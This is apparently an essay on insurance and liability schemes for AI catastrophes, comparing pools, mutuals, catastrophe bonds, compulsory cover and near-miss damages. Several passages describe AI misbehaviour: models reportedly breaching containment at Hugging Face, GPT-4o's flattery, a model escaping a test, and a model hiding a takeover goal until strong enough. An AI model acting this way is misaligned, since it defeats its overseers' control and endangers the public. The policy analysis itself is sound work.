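*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes. As CSIS describes it, private retention would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses, an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions would come next, and the government would cover losses above that. The paper labels the proportions in its diagram "illustrative", so these figures are a sketch rather than calculated amounts.

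Suppose five developers of equal size join a $20 billion pool, and a fault in one developer's model causes $60 billion of damage. Private insurers pay the first $500 million, the five developers pay $4 billion each, and taxpayers pay the remaining $39.5 billion. Each developer's share is about 25 times the most that a nuclear owner pays per reactor, because so few developers share the cost. The disaster might also reduce all five companies' sales just when they had to pay. A pool would therefore need a rule like NEIL's, which requires members to have a good credit rating or put up collateral.

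Equal shares would also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose one developer skips a precaution, which adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a loss that empties the pool. The pool's expected cost rises by $20 million a year, but that developer pays only $4 million of it. The other four pay $16 million, so they have good reason to want their rival inspected. To give the careless developer a similar incentive to reduce the risk, the pool would have to charge that developer more.

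The table compares this plan with four other proposals. They could be combined, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends exploring several of them together.

| Proposal | Who pays | What triggers payment | Does it reward prevention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered plan | Insurers, then all developers, then taxpayers | A catastrophe that meets the legal definition, with losses large enough to reach each layer | Partly, because developers pay before taxpayers do |
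| Mutual of developers | Its members | A loss that the mutual has agreed to cover | Yes, if it inspects members and charges risky ones more |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | An event defined in the bond | Only if safer developers can borrow on better terms |
| Compulsory cover | Insurers, from developers' premiums | A developer's liability for a catastrophe | Yes, but only for losses up to the required limit |
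| Damages for near misses | The developer responsible | A court judgment about a smaller accident | Strongly, if courts can estimate the larger risk |

### A mutual of developers

Trout prefers that AI developers insure one another through a mutual like NEIL. Members would pay according to their risk and how much they use their models. The mutual could also fund safety research that benefits all of them.

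A mutual with only a handful of members would be poor at spreading losses. Trout accepts that pooling isn't very effective for such risks but expects the main benefit to come from monitoring and safety rules. An insurer owned by a single developer would be less independent of the company it was supposed to check than a mutual, where no single member controls the board.

Members might still agree to hold one another to lax standards, since outsiders would bear any losses above the mutual's limit. They might also refuse to let inspectors hired by their competitors examine unreleased models. American antitrust law is a smaller obstacle because insurers are exempt from much of it. The exemption doesn't cover boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily keep a developer out.

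### Catastrophe bonds

An insurer can also borrow from investors by selling catastrophe bonds, which it doesn't have to repay if a disaster defined in the bond happens. Suppose it sells $200 million of these bonds. The money goes into a safe account, and the investors receive interest plus an extra payment for taking the risk. If the disaster happens, the insurer keeps the $200 million and uses it to pay claims. Because the money is already in the account, the insurer can still use it if the investors go bankrupt.

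*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests that a very large AI incident could prompt a market in AI catastrophe bonds, which would provide money quickly and move some of the risk away from insurers. But these bonds are expensive. If a $200 million bond covers an event with a 1% chance each year and investors want an extra 6%, the insurer pays $12 million a year for an expected payout of $2 million. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

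Some people hope the price of the bonds would reveal how dangerous investors think AI is. The paper gives two reasons to doubt this. Developers know far more than investors do, and somebody would have to carry out a costly assessment before selling the bonds.

Defining the event that triggers payment is also difficult. A bond that paid out whenever a named model was offline for 24 hours would be easy to settle, but it would pay nothing if the model stayed online and gave dangerous medical advice. A bond that paid out for "serious model failure" would cover both cases, but each would probably lead to a lawsuit over whether the term applied.

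### Compulsory cover

According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance like that required of nuclear plant operators. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a detailed version. Developers would be liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but they could sue only the developer. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to insure it.

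*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI developers should have to carry insurance with high limits that covers only catastrophes. They couldn't meet this requirement with captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover. With low limits, like OpenAI's reported $300 million, insurers would mostly be concerned with lawsuits. If developers didn't form a mutual insurer, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint company like American Nuclear Insurers. Trout's employer, AIUC, could gain from such a requirement.

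An insurance requirement would matter most for developers that otherwise couldn't pay damages, but it does less when the possible harm far exceeds the required cover. For the developer worth $100 billion, halving a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe was worth only $50 million a year. If the developer had to buy $20 billion of cover, the safeguard would also reduce its insurer's expected payouts by $10 million a year. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving, the developer would gain only $60 million a year and still wouldn't buy a safeguard costing $200 million.

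### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Weil co-wrote, courts would award larger punitive damages after a near miss, to reflect the loss that could have been expected beforehand. This could make developers pay for risks that no insurance policy or company could cover after a catastrophe, because they would pay while they still had money and the courts still worked.

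Suppose a developer's models have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe with $1 trillion of harm, or an expected harm of $100 million a year. The weakness that could cause the catastrophe also has a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing a minor accident that costs someone $10 million, so the developer would pay an average of $1 million a year in ordinary damages. If courts added $1 billion to the damages for each minor accident, the developer would expect to pay another $100 million a year, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe. It would then have a reason to buy the $200-million safeguard if the true risk were a few times higher.

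A court might consider such damages in a case like the intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. CSIS reports that the models touched no customer data, so ordinary compensation might be small. But they had found a previously unknown flaw in the system meant to contain them, and a more capable model might have used it to do much more harm.

The court would have difficulty establishing the 1-in-10,000 figure. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the right award is $10 billion by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal would work best alongside compulsory reporting. Some scholars would instead limit or ban punitive damages, because unpredictable awards make liability harder to insure. That would help the insurance market, but it would remove a payment that might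 have discouraged risks no insurer could cover.

### Reactors are easier to find than AI systems

CSIS supports a layered backstop but warns against copying Price-Anderson. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and overseen by one regulator. A foundation model might be part of millions of business processes, and one fault could cause losses in thousands of places that no single agency supervises.

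*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) defends the comparison with civilian nuclear power but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so if a law made developers liable, only a small number of companies would need to be insured and inspected, however many customers they had.

Such a law could make customers careless. If a hospital ignored a warning and used a model to set drug doses, its patients could sue only the developer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the developer could normally still try to recover what it paid from the hospital. That would give customers some reason to be careful, but it would lead to a second round of lawsuits.

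Models that anyone can download are harder to deal with, because the developer may not know who is using them. Harm can also cross borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) suggests using common funds and cooperation between national insurance pools to cover liabilities that exceed private insurance. An international nuclear agreement already does this on a small scale. It would currently add at most about $57 million after an accident in the United States, less than 0.4% of the $16.3 billion available under Price-Anderson.

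### Terrorism insurance and the cost of a government promise

Governments have also stepped in after insurers withdrew. Britain created Pool Re, a terrorism reinsurance pool, in 1993 after IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the market. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers faced $32.5 billion in losses and quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major building projects stalled because lenders often required that cover. In 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government shares the largest losses.

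*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns of a similar withdrawal after an AI disaster. It estimates that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which only $56 billion was for lives and property. Much of the rest came from consumers' fear, and the loss of insurance made the damage worse. A backstop agreed in advance could prevent some of this indirect damage.

A government backstop could also make companies less careful. The paper calls the terrorism program a "straight subsidy" and cites evidence that it created moral hazard. CSIS prefers Price-Anderson's structure for this reason, since the industry loses billions before the government pays anything. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but set the details only once there is loss data. The promise of a backstop can encourage developers to take risks even in years when nobody claims on it, so CSIS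 isn't quite right that a backstop that never pays would cost nothing.

But refusing to promise help may not avoid the problem. If a failed AI system shut down hospitals across the country, the government would probably help whatever it had said beforehand, and developers know this. The government could at least charge developers a premium and demand better security if it agreed on terms in advance.

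It could also punish carelessness directly, as the Department of Energy already does with the contractors that run its nuclear facilities. The department pays for all their liability to the public, but it can fine them for safety violations, and employees who knowingly and willfully break the rules can face criminal penalties.

### Deciding whether a catastrophe has happened

Every proposal for payouts after a disaster needs to define what counts as one. CSIS wants Congress to specify which kinds of model failure qualify, how large the total loss must be, and which official decides, as the Treasury secretary does for terrorism. Unclear wording can lead to long disputes, like the one between Merck and its insurers over NotPetya.

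An AI failure will be harder to define than a release of radiation. OpenAI changed GPT-4o on purpose, so a lawyer could argue that the model's flattery was a bad decision rather than a failure. If criminals used a model to attack power stations, the model might have worked as designed.

Whether losses count as one event or many could be just as contentious. Suppose a coding model puts the same security hole into the software of 5,000 companies, and each loses $2 million to break-ins over eight months, for a total of $10 billion. A backstop with a $500 million threshold would pay if the law treated the break-ins as one event, but would pay nothing if it treated each as a separate event, because each loss is far below the threshold.

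Congress could reduce such disputes by writing examples into the law and setting a period within which losses from one cause count together. Because Congress can't foresee every case, a quick decision by a named official may help victims more than a perfect definition would.

### Why nobody can insure against extinction

Even a well-designed scheme has limited money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion. A $20 billion pool would cover less than 0.2% of that. Governments could borrow much more to help survivors rebuild, but the money would not compensate the people who had died.

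Some researchers warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction. No payment could compensate for that, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. An insurer's expected payout for extinction is therefore zero whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion, and a safeguard that prevented only extinction would not lower the premium. The only way to deal with this risk is to prevent it, for example by not building a system that its developer can't control.

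Insurance might still reduce extinction risk indirectly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that covering smaller, related disasters could help control it. If a model escapes from a test and damages other companies' computers, an insurer that has to pay will want stronger containment, which could also stop a more dangerous model. Weil's proposal for near-miss damages also relies on precautions against smaller harms reducing the larger risk.

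The connection fails if the worst disaster comes without smaller ones first. A model with the goal of taking control might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed. It would cause no accidents before then, so its developer would pay no damages and its insurer would set a low premium based on the lack of claims.
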